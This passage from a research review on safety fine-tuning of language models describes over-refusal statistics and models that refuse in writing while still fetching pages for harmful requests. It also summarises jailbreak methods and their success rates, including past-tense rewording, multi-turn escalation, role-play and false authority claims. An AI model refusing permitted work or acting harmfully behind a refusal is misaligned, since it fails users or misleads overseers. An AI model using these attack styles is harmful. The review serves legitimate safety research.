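ThinkSafe lowered attack success and raised over-refusal on all three models. STAR-1 did the same on two of them, but made GPT-OSS-20B, which had been the safest, far more likely to comply with harmful requests. Training on another model's reasoning may have overwritten GPT-OSS-20B's existing safety behaviour.

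Ri and colleagues also question whether such training teaches models to deliberate. In four models that had not received this training, a simple classifier could usually predict from the internal state at the first reasoning token whether the model would refuse. When the written reasoning switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, 71% to 92% of the switches had no significant effect on the final answer. Neither ThinkSafe nor STAR-1 consistently increased the number of switches that had a significant effect. Ri and colleagues did not retrain a model with OpenAI's full procedure, which also includes reinforcement learning.

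### What people still supply

Every method based on principles or policies needs someone to write them. Wang and colleagues based their eight policies on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. One sentence in a policy can affect thousands of examples, so writing rules takes far less labour than labelling, but a mistake in a rule spreads further. Individual annotators' random errors partly cancel in a majority vote, whereas if a policy includes the BeaverTails rule against giving users their own relatives' contact details, every generated example on the subject will repeat it.

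**The seed requests.** Language models can multiply and rewrite harmful requests, but they need examples to start from. Several of STAR-1's sources, including HarmBench and BeaverTails, contain requests written by people. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues sorted 2,949 requests into topics by hand and turned them into 61,830 by applying about 20 attack styles. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate the scenarios from sections of the constitution, so people mainly decided what kinds of situation to cover. Such decisions can leave gaps even when labels are plentiful, as the missing tool use in Claude 4's training shows.

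When a language model selects the training data, its mistakes affect the result. Kutasov and colleagues tried choosing transcripts with the reward model from Claude's RLHF training, but this worked even less well than keeping those with good behaviour. They think the reward model's scores did not accurately reflect good behaviour in these situations.

Checking a judge takes much less labour than labelling the data, but the checks are often limited. One professional reviewed 200 of the look-alikes in LIS and found 91% suitable, which suggests that about 100 of all 1,200 are unsuitable. Five of the DPO study's researchers labelled 1,000 answers to test the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. On answers that people didn't mark as uncertain, the classifier agreed with them 77.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with one another. By that standard, it makes errors about as often as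 a person does. It agreed less often with the two women than with the three men, but the group is too small to show why.

A developer needs tests that differ from the training data. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like those in the test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it elsewhere. The problem remains even when AI does the research. Anthropic had AI agents propose training methods for ten alignment failures and calls the results early positive signals. It cautions that its evaluations are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour and that it did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

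## Attack styles that the training data did not contain

A test shows how far refusal generalises only if it contains something that the safety training data did not. Suppose a model's refusal data consist of short English requests for a stranger's home address, each followed by a refusal. Five kinds of test would then contain something unseen:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Harmful topic | A plain request for a stranger's medical records |
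| Wording | The request for the address, presented as part of a story |
| Language | The same request in a language other than English |
| Length of the conversation | A chat that reaches the request over several turns |
| Setting | The same request to a model that can search the web |

Strictly speaking, new wording, a new language and a longer conversation are unseen attack styles because they change the form of the request. A new topic or setting does not change the form, but it can still expose a gap in the training data.

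Most tests differ from the training data in only one respect. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested rank-1 LoRA, for example, the harmful requests were new but as plainly worded as those in training. A low attack success rate on such a test is evidence that the model refuses new requests, but it doesn't measure whether the model refuses disguised ones. A style missing from the fine-tuning data may also have appeared in the model's earlier training. Chat models that researchers download for experiments have usually had safety training from their developers, and outsiders rarely know which styles that training included.

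### From limited data to failed refusals

The argument that safety fine-tuning fails on unseen attack styles has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The training pairs come from styles that the developers already know.
2. The model learns features of those pairs more than the harmful meaning behind them.
3. A new style lacks those features.
4. The model therefore fails to refuse.

The first premise is almost true by definition, since nobody can deliberately collect a style that nobody has thought of. How much it matters depends on how quickly developers learn of new styles. Each round of red-teaming for the Beaver models added attacks that had worked on the previous model, and a language model that generates training requests can produce styles that no person listed.

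Outsiders cannot check whether a commercial model's training data contained a given attack style. Researchers who find a working jailbreak often infer that its style was missing from the data, but they cannot then use the same success as evidence that missing styles cause failures.

### What the model learns from refusal pairs

The best support for the second premise comes from experiments with an artificial language in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024). Each input combines an operation with an object, much as "design" can combine with "bicycle" or "bomb". Many operations are safe with some objects and unsafe with others, so the model has to consider both. The researchers first trained a small model to carry out the operations, then used supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning to train it to give a fixed refusal for unsafe combinations.

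To see how the model told the two kinds of input apart, they averaged its activations for safe inputs ($\mu_S$) and for unsafe inputs ($\mu_U$). For an input $x$ with activations $a(x)$, they computed

$$\tau(x) = \lVert a(x) - \mu_U \rVert - \lVert a(x) - \mu_S \rVert$$

An input that is 8 from the unsafe average and 3 from the safe average scores $+5$, so the model represents it more like a safe input. After safety training, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. Stronger training methods pushed the clusters further apart. The chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B showed similar clusters for ordinary English instructions.

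The weight change from safety training acted mainly on unsafe inputs and left safe ones almost untouched. It had little effect on unsafe inputs that were disguised. In one test, some operations had a second name that meant exactly the same thing but never occurred in the safety data. When unsafe inputs with the second name got past the training, their activations resembled those of safe inputs, and the weight change barely affected them. The more effective an attack was, the closer its inputs' activations were to those of safe inputs.

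Jain and colleagues analysed disguised inputs only in the artificial language, and only those that succeeded. A model must process a request it complies with differently from one it refuses, so some resemblance to safe inputs would be expected whatever the cause. Another result suggests that disguises do not remove every feature the model has learned. When Jain and colleagues scaled up the weight change from supervised fine-tuning beyond its trained size, the model resisted jailbreaks better and still handled safe inputs well. Scaling would probably have done little if disguised inputs had lacked all the relevant features.

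A model can also recognise harm and still comply, as Zhao and colleagues' separate directions for harm and refusal suggest.

Some evidence suggests that models respond to more than telltale words. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models a tool that fetches a web page, measured how often the models used it for harmful requests, and then replaced parts of 147 requests with neutral phrases. Replacing the requested action raised tool use by 19 percentage points on average, while replacing the topic raised it by 8. When the user asked for something protective or educational about the same harmful topic, six of the seven models fetched the page almost every time.

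The action the user wanted therefore mattered more than the subject. But the replacements changed the wording as well as the meaning, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. All the requests were also plainly worded. A model may respond to something close to harmful meaning in familiar styles but fail to detect it in others.

### Mismatched generalisation and a change of tense

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the third premise its usual name, mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that safety training never reaches. For example, a harmful request in a rare language or a cipher can get past refusals that the model learned in plain English. Larger models can make the mismatch worse because they acquire more abilities while the safety data stay the same.

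Wei and colleagues also describe competing objectives, where a request makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. This conflict could arise even in an attack style that the training data contain, so gaps in the data do not explain every jailbreak.

A very small change of wording can be enough to get past refusal training. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used a language model to put 100 harmful requests into the past tense. They allowed 20 attempts per request and counted a success if GPT-4 judged any of the answers harmful. They then repeated the test with the future tense. The table gives results for five of their eight original models.

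| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

R2D2 had been trained to resist one automated attack, yet it did worst on all three tests. GPT-4o's past-tense figure was 65% and 73% under two other judges, so the exact level is uncertain, but it is far higher than for direct requests in every case. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, also failed on 84% and 78% of requests, though their answers were often less specific. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

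Andriushchenko and Flammarion believe that the refusal data contained too few requests in the past tense. They could not inspect the data, so they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense requests with refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations. The requests covered 50 of the 100 harmful behaviours, and they tested the fine-tuned model on past-tense requests about the other 50.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Attack success, past tense | Over-refusal |
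|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples thus closed the gap, and the protection carried over to new topics. This fits the third premise, but it also shows that a developer can repair a known weakness with little data. It does not prove that missing examples caused the weakness, because training on an attack may fix a failure with another cause. For instance, the models may treat questions about the past as history and therefore as harmless, which they usually are. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest this as one reason the attack worked less well in the future tense. Their over-refusal test matched harmless requests to the harmful ones by topic, not by tense, so it can't show whether the fine-tuned model also began to refuse ordinary questions about history.

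Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite studies in which safety training in English carried over to other languages, even though a new language looks like a much bigger change to a person than a new tense. They suggest that models represent the same sentence similarly in different languages but must represent different tenses differently. Whether or not this explanation is right, people can't reliably predict whether refusal will carry over from one request to another by how different the two look.

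### When refusal does carry over

Several earlier results show that training on known attack styles gives some protection against new ones, so the argument does not hold in full. Mou and colleagues' LoRA training on one set of jailbreaks stopped most of the attacks that had previously succeeded in another set, WildJailbreak. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' DPO training helped less against attack styles that they had deliberately kept out of the data.

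The size of the first result may depend as much on the benchmark as on the method. Two datasets can contain the same families of attack, such as role-play and fiction, so the new requests in a test may come in partly familiar styles. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues ran a stricter test by holding out whole styles, but the developers of the original chat models may already have trained them on those styles.

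The evidence that variety in the training data improves safety is also mixed. Li and colleagues made a model safer by selecting more varied requests, but Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding attack styles. The second result suggests that protection extends somewhat beyond the training examples, because otherwise each added style should have brought a clear gain.

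A cleaner experiment would safety-train two copies of the same base model, one on data that excludes a given attack style and one on data that includes it. Suppose that style succeeds 60% of the time before safety training, 25% after training on other styles, and 5% after training that includes it. Training on other styles would then account for 35 of the 55 percentage points that safety training can remove, so about 64% of the protection carried over. Repeating this for many styles would measure how much refusal generalises.

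### Thirteen attacks on ten models

The survey that Xu and colleagues published in May 2026 includes one of the broadest comparisons of attack styles. They ran 13 attacks on ten models, using 200 harmful goals from HarmBench and limiting multi-turn attacks to 20 turns. GPT-4o judged the answers, Llama Guard provided a second opinion, and people settled disagreements. The table shows six of the ten models.

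| Model | Average attack success | Least successful attack | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.2% | 9.5% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6% | 11.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.8% | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6% | 0.0% | 64.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2% | 1.0% | 79.5% |
| o1-mini | 16.8% | 0.0% | 68.5% |

The newest of these models came out in 2025, so the figures do not describe the assistants of late 2026. Improvement across the tested models was uneven. Some attacks that almost always worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo failed completely on o1-mini, while others still succeeded more than half the time. Later models were not always better protected, and Qwen3-235B did slightly worse on average than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

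New topics made much less difference than new attack styles. Xu and colleagues repeated the attacks with a second set of goals, chosen to overlap little with HarmBench. The average success rate rose to about 25% against o1-mini and stayed at around 22% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Changing the attack could shift the success rate against either model by more than 60 percentage points.

Every model was vulnerable in long conversations. One attack that builds up to its goal over several turns succeeded 61% of the time on average and at least 25% of the time on each model. Xu and colleagues explain that most safety data consist of short exchanges with a single request, so a long conversation moves away from anything the model was trained to refuse. The original Safe RLHF work has the same gap because it covered only single-turn conversations.

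They also added five defences to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, one at a time, and measured the relative fall in attack success:

$$\nu = \frac{\alpha - \alpha_d}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate without the defence and $\alpha_d$ the rate with it. The only defence that changed the weights was Circuit Breaker, which trains a model to divert its internal state when harmful text begins to form. Averaged over the 13 attacks, it cut success by about 72% on Mistral and 77% on Llama. But it cut the multi-turn attack on Llama by only 24%, from 68% to about 51%.

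Defenses other than fine-tuning can also have uneven coverage. A filter that reads the model's internal state reduced attack success by at least 96% for 11 of the 13 attacks, but by only 20% to 49% for the multi-turn attack and one that uses other languages.

### From written refusals to tool calls

A model that can use tools may do harm before it writes an answer. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, from October 2026, each harmful request came with a web address, and the model could decide whether to fetch the page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model fetched the page, it also refused the request in writing. Someone who read only the text would have counted these cases as successful refusals.

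The researchers then tested whether training on written refusals also reduces harmful tool calls. They fine-tuned each of the seven models (3 to 12 billion parameters) on 80 harmful requests with refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. The training data contained no tool calls. The test used 296 other harmful requests, worded plainly like those in the training data.

| Model | Harmful requests that led to a call, before | After |
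|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 51% |
| Hermes-3 8B | 85% | 30% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 90% | 28% |

These three models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. Refusal training can therefore carry over to a setting absent from its data, even with very few examples. *Teaching Claude Why* found that safety training on ordinary chat left a gap when the model acted with tools. The two findings differ, but they are compatible if chat training carries over only partly to tool use, and even the best of these three models still fetched the page for more than a quarter of harmful requests.

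The other four runs were inconclusive. Two models stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, another began to repeat fragments of tool calls, and the smallest used the tool for only 81% of harmless requests. Nawal and colleagues used one training recipe and one random seed per model, and describe the experiment as a pilot.

A fall in tool calls does not necessarily mean an equal fall in harmful answers, because a model can still give a harmful answer from memory. Before the training, Mistral 7B rarely fetched the page, but it gave a harmful answer from memory in 64.5% of the cases where it made no call.

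### Spreading refusal across the network

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, November 2026) obtained broad improvements without adding any examples of the attack styles it tested. It starts from the observation that refusal often depends on a small set of neurons. Its method disables these neurons step by step while training the model with DPO, which forces other parts of the network to learn to refuse. At the end, it switches the disabled neurons back on.

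The training set had 1,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 1,000 harmless examples to preserve normal behaviour. The researchers tested four chat models on ten attack styles, including role-play, false claims of authority and other forms of persuasion, with 440 requests in each style.

| Model | Average attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.3% | 17.8% |
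| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 68.8% | 27.2% |

This suggests that not every new attack style needs its own training examples, but the protection was stronger against some styles than others. On Qwen3 4B, the success rate of role-play attacks fell from 52% to 7%, while that of attacks falsely claiming expert approval fell only from 94% to 58%.

It is also unclear how much the disabled neurons contributed. On Gemma, DPO with the same data but no disabled neurons protected much less than the full method against an attack that tampers with the model's internals. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not report that comparison for disguised requests, so ordinary DPO may account for much of the improvement on them. All four models had also had safety training from their developers, and the new training may have strengthened that existing protection rather than extended it.

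### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set contains attacks that someone wrote before the test began. A real attacker can keep trying, choose whichever style works and revise a request after each refusal. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

An attack that works only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Attempts on the same request are not independent, however, because some requests are harder than others. In the tense study, one attempt succeeded on 57% of requests with GPT-4o, and 20 attempts succeeded on 88%. If every request had carried the same 57% chance, 20 attempts would have succeeded on almost all of them. The attack failed all 20 times on the remaining 12%, but an attacker could have tried another style.

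The choice of attack style matters even more than persistence. The 13 attacks in the survey had an average success rate of 17% against o1-mini, but the best one succeeded 69% of the time. An attacker who could choose a different attack for each goal would do at least as well as the best single attack.

Fixed tests also become outdated as developers learn to block the attacks in them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the change of tense with an older automated attack prepared on another model. The figures use Llama 3 70B as the judge.

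| Model | Older automated attack | Past tense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 65% |

Judged by the older attack alone, GPT-4o had almost solved the problem. Judged by the newer one, it was less safe than its predecessor.

In an adaptive test, the attacker would know about the defence, choose among attack styles and have a stated budget of attempts. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko partly did this by tripling the budget of an attacker who can alter the model's internals. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much useful harmful content the answers contain, the attack's score on Llama 3 8B rose from 0.11 to 0.25, compared with 0.81 for the unprotected model. The defence held up fairly well, but the test with the smaller budget had overstated its strength. The attacker also kept the same strategy, and the ten tests with disguised requests used fixed prompts. It is still unknown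 how the trained models would fare against someone who reworded each request until it worked.

### Low attack success from refusing too much

A model can resist an unseen attack style without recognising it, by refusing more prompts of every kind. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko compared three defences on Llama 3 8B, using the same ten attack styles and 100 harmless prompts from XSTest.

| Defence | Average attack success | Over-refusal |
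|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 5% |
| Deep Refusal | 21.8% | 48% |
| Circuit Breaker | 16.1% | 4% |
| Addition by Subtraction | 17.8% | 1% |

Deep Refusal, a rival fine-tuning method, more than halved attack success, but indiscriminate refusal could account for most of the improvement. Over-refusal rose from 5% to 48%, as it would if the model simply refused 45% of the requests it would otherwise have answered, harmful or not. That alone would lower attack success from 48.3% to about 26%. Only the remaining drop of about five percentage points is possible evidence that the model had learned to recognize disguised harmful requests.

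The same explanation doesn't fit the other two defences, because their over-refusal did not rise. But their low over-refusal rates were measured on prompts that resemble their training data. Addition by Subtraction trained on 150 other prompts from XSTest, and Circuit Breaker's training data included the whole set. A model can learn to answer one benchmark's harmless prompts that look harmful and still refuse others, so over-refusal, like attack success, needs to be tested on unseen requests.

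## Unneeded refusals and safety rules fixed at training time

A hospital pharmacist who asks a language model which common painkillers are most dangerous in an overdose needs a full answer. If the same question comes up in an app for children, the model should be cautious and perhaps suggest talking to an adult or a helpline.

A model may refuse a pharmacist's question that its rules allow because it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one. This is over-refusal, and better training can reduce it without changing the rules. A model may also refuse because its rules, written for the general public, forbid the question. In that case, the model is applying the rules correctly, but they are unsuitable for pharmacists and have to be replaced.

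### Measuring over-refusal

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that a model refuses. Most tests use harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used five test sets. The last column shows how often Qwen2.5-7B refused after ordinary training on refusal data.

| Test set | Harmless requests | Who wrote and checked them | Refused |
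|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | People | 34% |
| CoCoNot | 379 | People and GPT-4 | 13% |
| OKTest | 300 | GPT-4, with human review | 13% |
| OR-Bench | 1,319 | Language models | 66% |
| PHTest | 3,269 | Language models | 20% |

The same model therefore over-refuses 13% or 66% of the time, depending on the test. The rate also depends on how refusals are scored. Lu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, which can miss evasive answers without those phrases. Ri and colleagues averaged the results of four classifiers. Every test set also relies on a prior judgment of which requests are harmless, so none can show whether a model's rules suit a hospital.

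### Why refusal data cause over-refusal

Lu and colleagues trained three base models with rank-8 LoRA on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As training continued, the models refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless requests that resembled them. In the early and middle stages, they even refused ordinary requests, such as one about how hurricanes form, with a probability of about 10%.

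Their explanation starts from what one training step does to other requests. Let $z(x)$ be the model's score for opening its answer to $x$ with a refusal. A step that raises this score changes the score for another request $x'$ by roughly

$$\Delta z(x') \approx \eta\, \nabla z(x') \cdot \nabla z(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and each gradient $\nabla z$ shows which weight changes would raise that score fastest. Suppose the gradient is $(3,1)$ for a harmful request, $(2,2)$ for a look-alike and $(0,1)$ for an ordinary request. With $\eta = 0.1$, training on the harmful request raises its own score by 1.0, the look-alike's by 0.8 and the ordinary request's by 0.1.

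In a sample of 25 requests of each type, the measured similarity between harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them stayed high throughout training. Refusal data alone therefore did little to teach the model to tell them apart. The analysis covers only the first token of the answer, though that token often determines whether the model refuses.

#### Separating look-alikes first

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose contrastive refinement, a training stage that comes before ordinary refusal training. It uses 250 look-alikes and 500 harmful requests, without any answers. It makes the model's internal activations more similar for requests of the same type and less similar for requests of different types, giving the most weight to the pairs that are hardest to separate. The layers above a chosen layer stay frozen during this stage.

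In *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a method for reducing unneeded refusals without changing the model's weights. They argue that words like "kill" occur mostly in harmful training requests, so models learn to associate those words with refusal. In their measurements, harmless requests that look harmful drew less attention to the noun that makes them harmless (for example, "process") than other requests did. Strengthening that attention did not help, so they looked for attention heads, the small units that move information between tokens, that react too strongly to harmless nouns in suspicious sentences. Their method reduces the influence of those heads when the first token of an answer leans towards refusal.

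The table gives over-refusal, averaged over four sets, followed by the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests. The average excludes XSTest because contrastive refinement used it for training.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal data only | 22.5% / 28% | 28.0% / 5% | 18.3% / 7% |
| Look-alikes added to the training data | 22.5% / 23% | 22.5% / 5% | 18.3% / 9% |
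| Contrastive refinement first | 11.8% / 19% | 12.0% / 6% | 8.5% / 9% |
| Turning down attention heads | 10.5% / 23% | 7.5% / 8% | 6.5% / 10% |

Both methods cut over-refusal by roughly half or more, but they also slightly raised the share of harmful answers on the two larger models. A rise from 5% to 8% means 60% more harmful answers, even though it looks small beside the fall in over-refusal. Both methods also lowered Llama's scores on two sets of science questions by four to six percentage points.

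Adding look-alikes to the training data helped much less here than in the earlier experiments with LIS, possibly because the model saw too few of them. Look-alikes made up half of the examples in the LIS experiments, but only a few hundred of more than 20,000 here.

### Over-refusal against attack success

Ri and colleagues tested STAR-1 and ThinkSafe as part of a comparison, published in June 2026, of six training methods on four reasoning models. None of the 24 combinations lowered both attack success and over-refusal, and at least six raised both.

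Qwen3-8B complied with most harmful requests at the start, so it had the most room to improve. The last column gives the estimated attack success if the model had refused the same extra share of harmful requests as of harmless ones.

| Training method | Over-refusal | Attack success | Attack success from indiscriminate refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 86.9% | – |
| SafeKey | 28.0% | 56.3% | 66.6% |
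| RAPO | 35.0% | 34.7% | 60.1% |
| R1-ACT | 37.8% | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| ThinkSafe | 44.6% | 30.9% | 51.2% |
| STAIR | 45.3% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| STAR-1 | 45.5% | 41.0% | 50.4% |

R1-ACT, which adds a harm-assessment step to the model's reasoning, did no better than indiscriminate refusal, and STAIR did slightly worse. ThinkSafe and RAPO did 20 to 25 points better, so they taught the model to distinguish some harmful requests from harmless ones. But the gain did not carry over reliably. On Phi-4-Reasoning, RAPO raised attack success from 47.3% to 55.4% and over-refusal from 38.5% to 53.4%.

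Methods that leave the model's weights unchanged face the same trade-off. Ri and colleagues also tested three methods that insert safety reminders into the model's reasoning. On Phi-4-Reasoning, these methods cut attack success to about 32%, but over-refusal rose above 70%.

These results look much worse than those for contrastive refinement, partly because the tests differ. Ri and colleagues chose difficult harmful requests because their models already handled almost all the standard ones safely. Lu and colleagues used more familiar test sets, on which their two larger models were already more than 90% safe. Contrastive refinement might also have a steeper trade-off on the harder requests.

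### Where the rules are stored

A model that never over-refuses could still fail the pharmacist. In Safe RLHF, annotators follow guidelines, including any rule about overdoses, when they label responses for safety. Those labels train the cost model, which is then used to train the language model under a cost limit. The released weights combine the effects of all these steps, so they contain no separate entry for overdoses that a hospital could edit.

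| Change | Work in Safe RLHF | Work in low-rank refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| New or withdrawn harm category | Revise the guidelines, relabel the affected answers, retrain the cost model and then the language model | Change the affected training pairs and retrain the add-on |
| New limit on average cost | Retrain the language model with the same cost model | None, as there is no limit |
| Exception for one customer | The work for a new category, plus separate weights for that customer | A separate add-on for that customer |

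The developer also has to retest attack success and over-refusal after each change. Removing a category can be harder than adding one. If a chat model already refuses questions about overdoses, deleting such refusals from the new training data will not make it answer, so the developer has to add examples of good answers.

Raising the limit would not solve the hospital's problem either. A single limit covers all harm, so raising it would allow worse answers about fraud as well as fuller answers about medicines. More careful labelling would not produce one set of rules that suits every setting, because annotators differ in their values as well as in their accuracy.

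### Rules in the prompt

In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) train a model once to follow whatever safety rules are in its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. A hospital and a children's app can then use the same weights with different rules.

The training data pair each request with several sets of rules, only some of which allow it. The researchers made 2,560 sets by combining eight categories of risk with ten templates. They scored each candidate answer by its errors, with a small penalty (say, 0.1) for a risk that the rules allow, a medium one (say, 1) for not answering, and a large one (say, 3) for a forbidden risk.

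| Answer to the painkiller question | Error under hospital rules | Error under children's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.1 | 3 |
| Refusal | 1 | 1 |

The full answer is preferred under the hospital's rules, and the refusal is preferred under the children's. The researchers built 122,000 preference pairs this way and trained on them with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. They left weapons, drugs and sexual content out of the training rules to test the model on new rules. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B.

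| | Known rules: helpful and safe | Known rules: helpful but unsafe | New rules: helpful and safe | New rules: helpful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt, no extra training | 23.7% | 2.0% | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| Rules in the prompt, with training | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |

"Unsafe" here means the answer broke the rules in the prompt. The training greatly increased the number of useful answers, even under new rules, but it also more than doubled the number that broke them. In a smaller test with rules written by people, Zhang and colleagues found the most failures on requests that the rules only partly allowed. General ability fell by about one point on average.

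The experiments used models from 2024, and newer models may follow written rules better without special training. The method also needed a large training set before anyone could change a rule without retraining the model. Avoiding retraining for each customer matters most to a provider with many customers.

### Changing the limit while the model writes

If only the limit changes, a developer may not need to retrain the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a July 2026 paper, calls its method LARA. It keeps the reward model and cost model from Safe RLHF but leaves the language model frozen:

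1. The frozen model writes several answers to each prompt in a small calibration set.
2. The reward model and the cost model score them.
3. A search finds the multiplier $\lambda$ at which the average cost would just meet the limit.
4. In use, the model writes several answers to each request, and the system returns the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$.

The search is quick because the average cost can only fall as $\lambda$ rises. In the earlier example with two possible answers, a limit of $-1$ required a weight of 0.525. If the developer relaxes the limit to 0, the required weight drops to 0.25. Safe RLHF would need a new training run to reach it, whereas LARA needs only a new calculation.

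In tests on Llama 3.2 3B, the calculated multiplier was 0.6. With no penalty for cost, the cost model rated the chosen answers very harmful, and a multiplier of 2 reduced helpfulness for little extra safety. Safe RLHF still gave the best balance of all the methods tested. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, the choice of multiplier hardly mattered. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* attributes this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models). That may be right, but the evidence for the benefit then depends on scores from models much like those that guided the choice.

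LARA also has to generate and score several answers for every request, and if every candidate answer to the pharmacist is a refusal, reranking can't produce a useful one. Its limit still applies to average cost, and the calculation is exact only for choosing among complete answers, not for steering each word. A new harm category still requires new labels and a new cost model.

### Judging answers against a written policy

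Another option is to check each answer with a separate model that reads the rules when it runs. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health company that wants to allow general wellness advice but forbid diagnoses and prescriptions. With this system, the company would only have to change the document that contains the rules.

CourtGuard finds the passages in the policy most relevant to an answer. One language model then argues that the answer is harmful and another defends it, usually for two rounds. A judge model scores the policy breach and the practical danger, each from 1 to 3. A total of 2 or 3 means the answer is safe, 4 means it is borderline, and 5 or 6 means it is unsafe.

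Suleymanov and colleagues tested a change of rules by replacing the safety policy with Wikipedia's vandalism policy and having the system judge 100 edits. It got 90% right, compared with 86% for the same underlying model without the debate, but a difference of four edits is too small to show that the debate helps. On eight safety datasets, the system averaged 87% accuracy, one point above the best fixed classifier. Its main benefit is therefore flexibility rather than accuracy. The drawbacks are that every check requires a search and several model calls, weaker models sometimes break the required format, and a badly written policy produces bad verdicts.

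In October 2025, OpenAI released a simpler tool, a pair of open-weight reasoning models that read a developer's policy and classify messages or answers under it (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The smaller model matched CourtGuard's 90% on the Wikipedia edits. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger one scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, ahead of GPT-5's 43.2%. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks, so written rules do not remove the need for safety labels. Checking everything can also take too much computing power and time, according to TechInformed.

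Moving the rules into a separate model does not prevent unneeded refusals either. In *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, Slater (2025) tested Llama Guard 4, a classifier with a fixed set of harm categories. The classifier missed 7.88% of 520 attacks but flagged 43.08% of 520 harmless requests.

This kind of judge also can only make a system stricter. It can stop a general-purpose model from giving a child details about overdoses, but it can't make the model answer a pharmacist's question that the model has learned to refuse. A hospital would need to pair the judge with a more permissive language model.

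### Safe-completions

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that refusal training focuses on the user's apparent intent, so a small change of wording can turn a refusal into full compliance. Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, bases training on the safety of the answer instead. Given a doubtful request, the model can answer fully, give only general information, or decline with a reason and a safer alternative.

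It builds on deliberative alignment but uses a different reward in the reinforcement learning stage:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal or suggesting a good alternative. The painkiller question might produce these scores in a general assistant:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
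| Detailed figures for an overdose | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General warning, with sources of help | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The reward is the product of an answer's helpfulness and safety scores, so an answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. The product applies to each answer separately, whereas Safe RLHF limits the average cost across answers.

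Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in whether they received refusal training or safe-completion training. People compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, some of them harmless. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% after refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. The share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower with safe-completion training.

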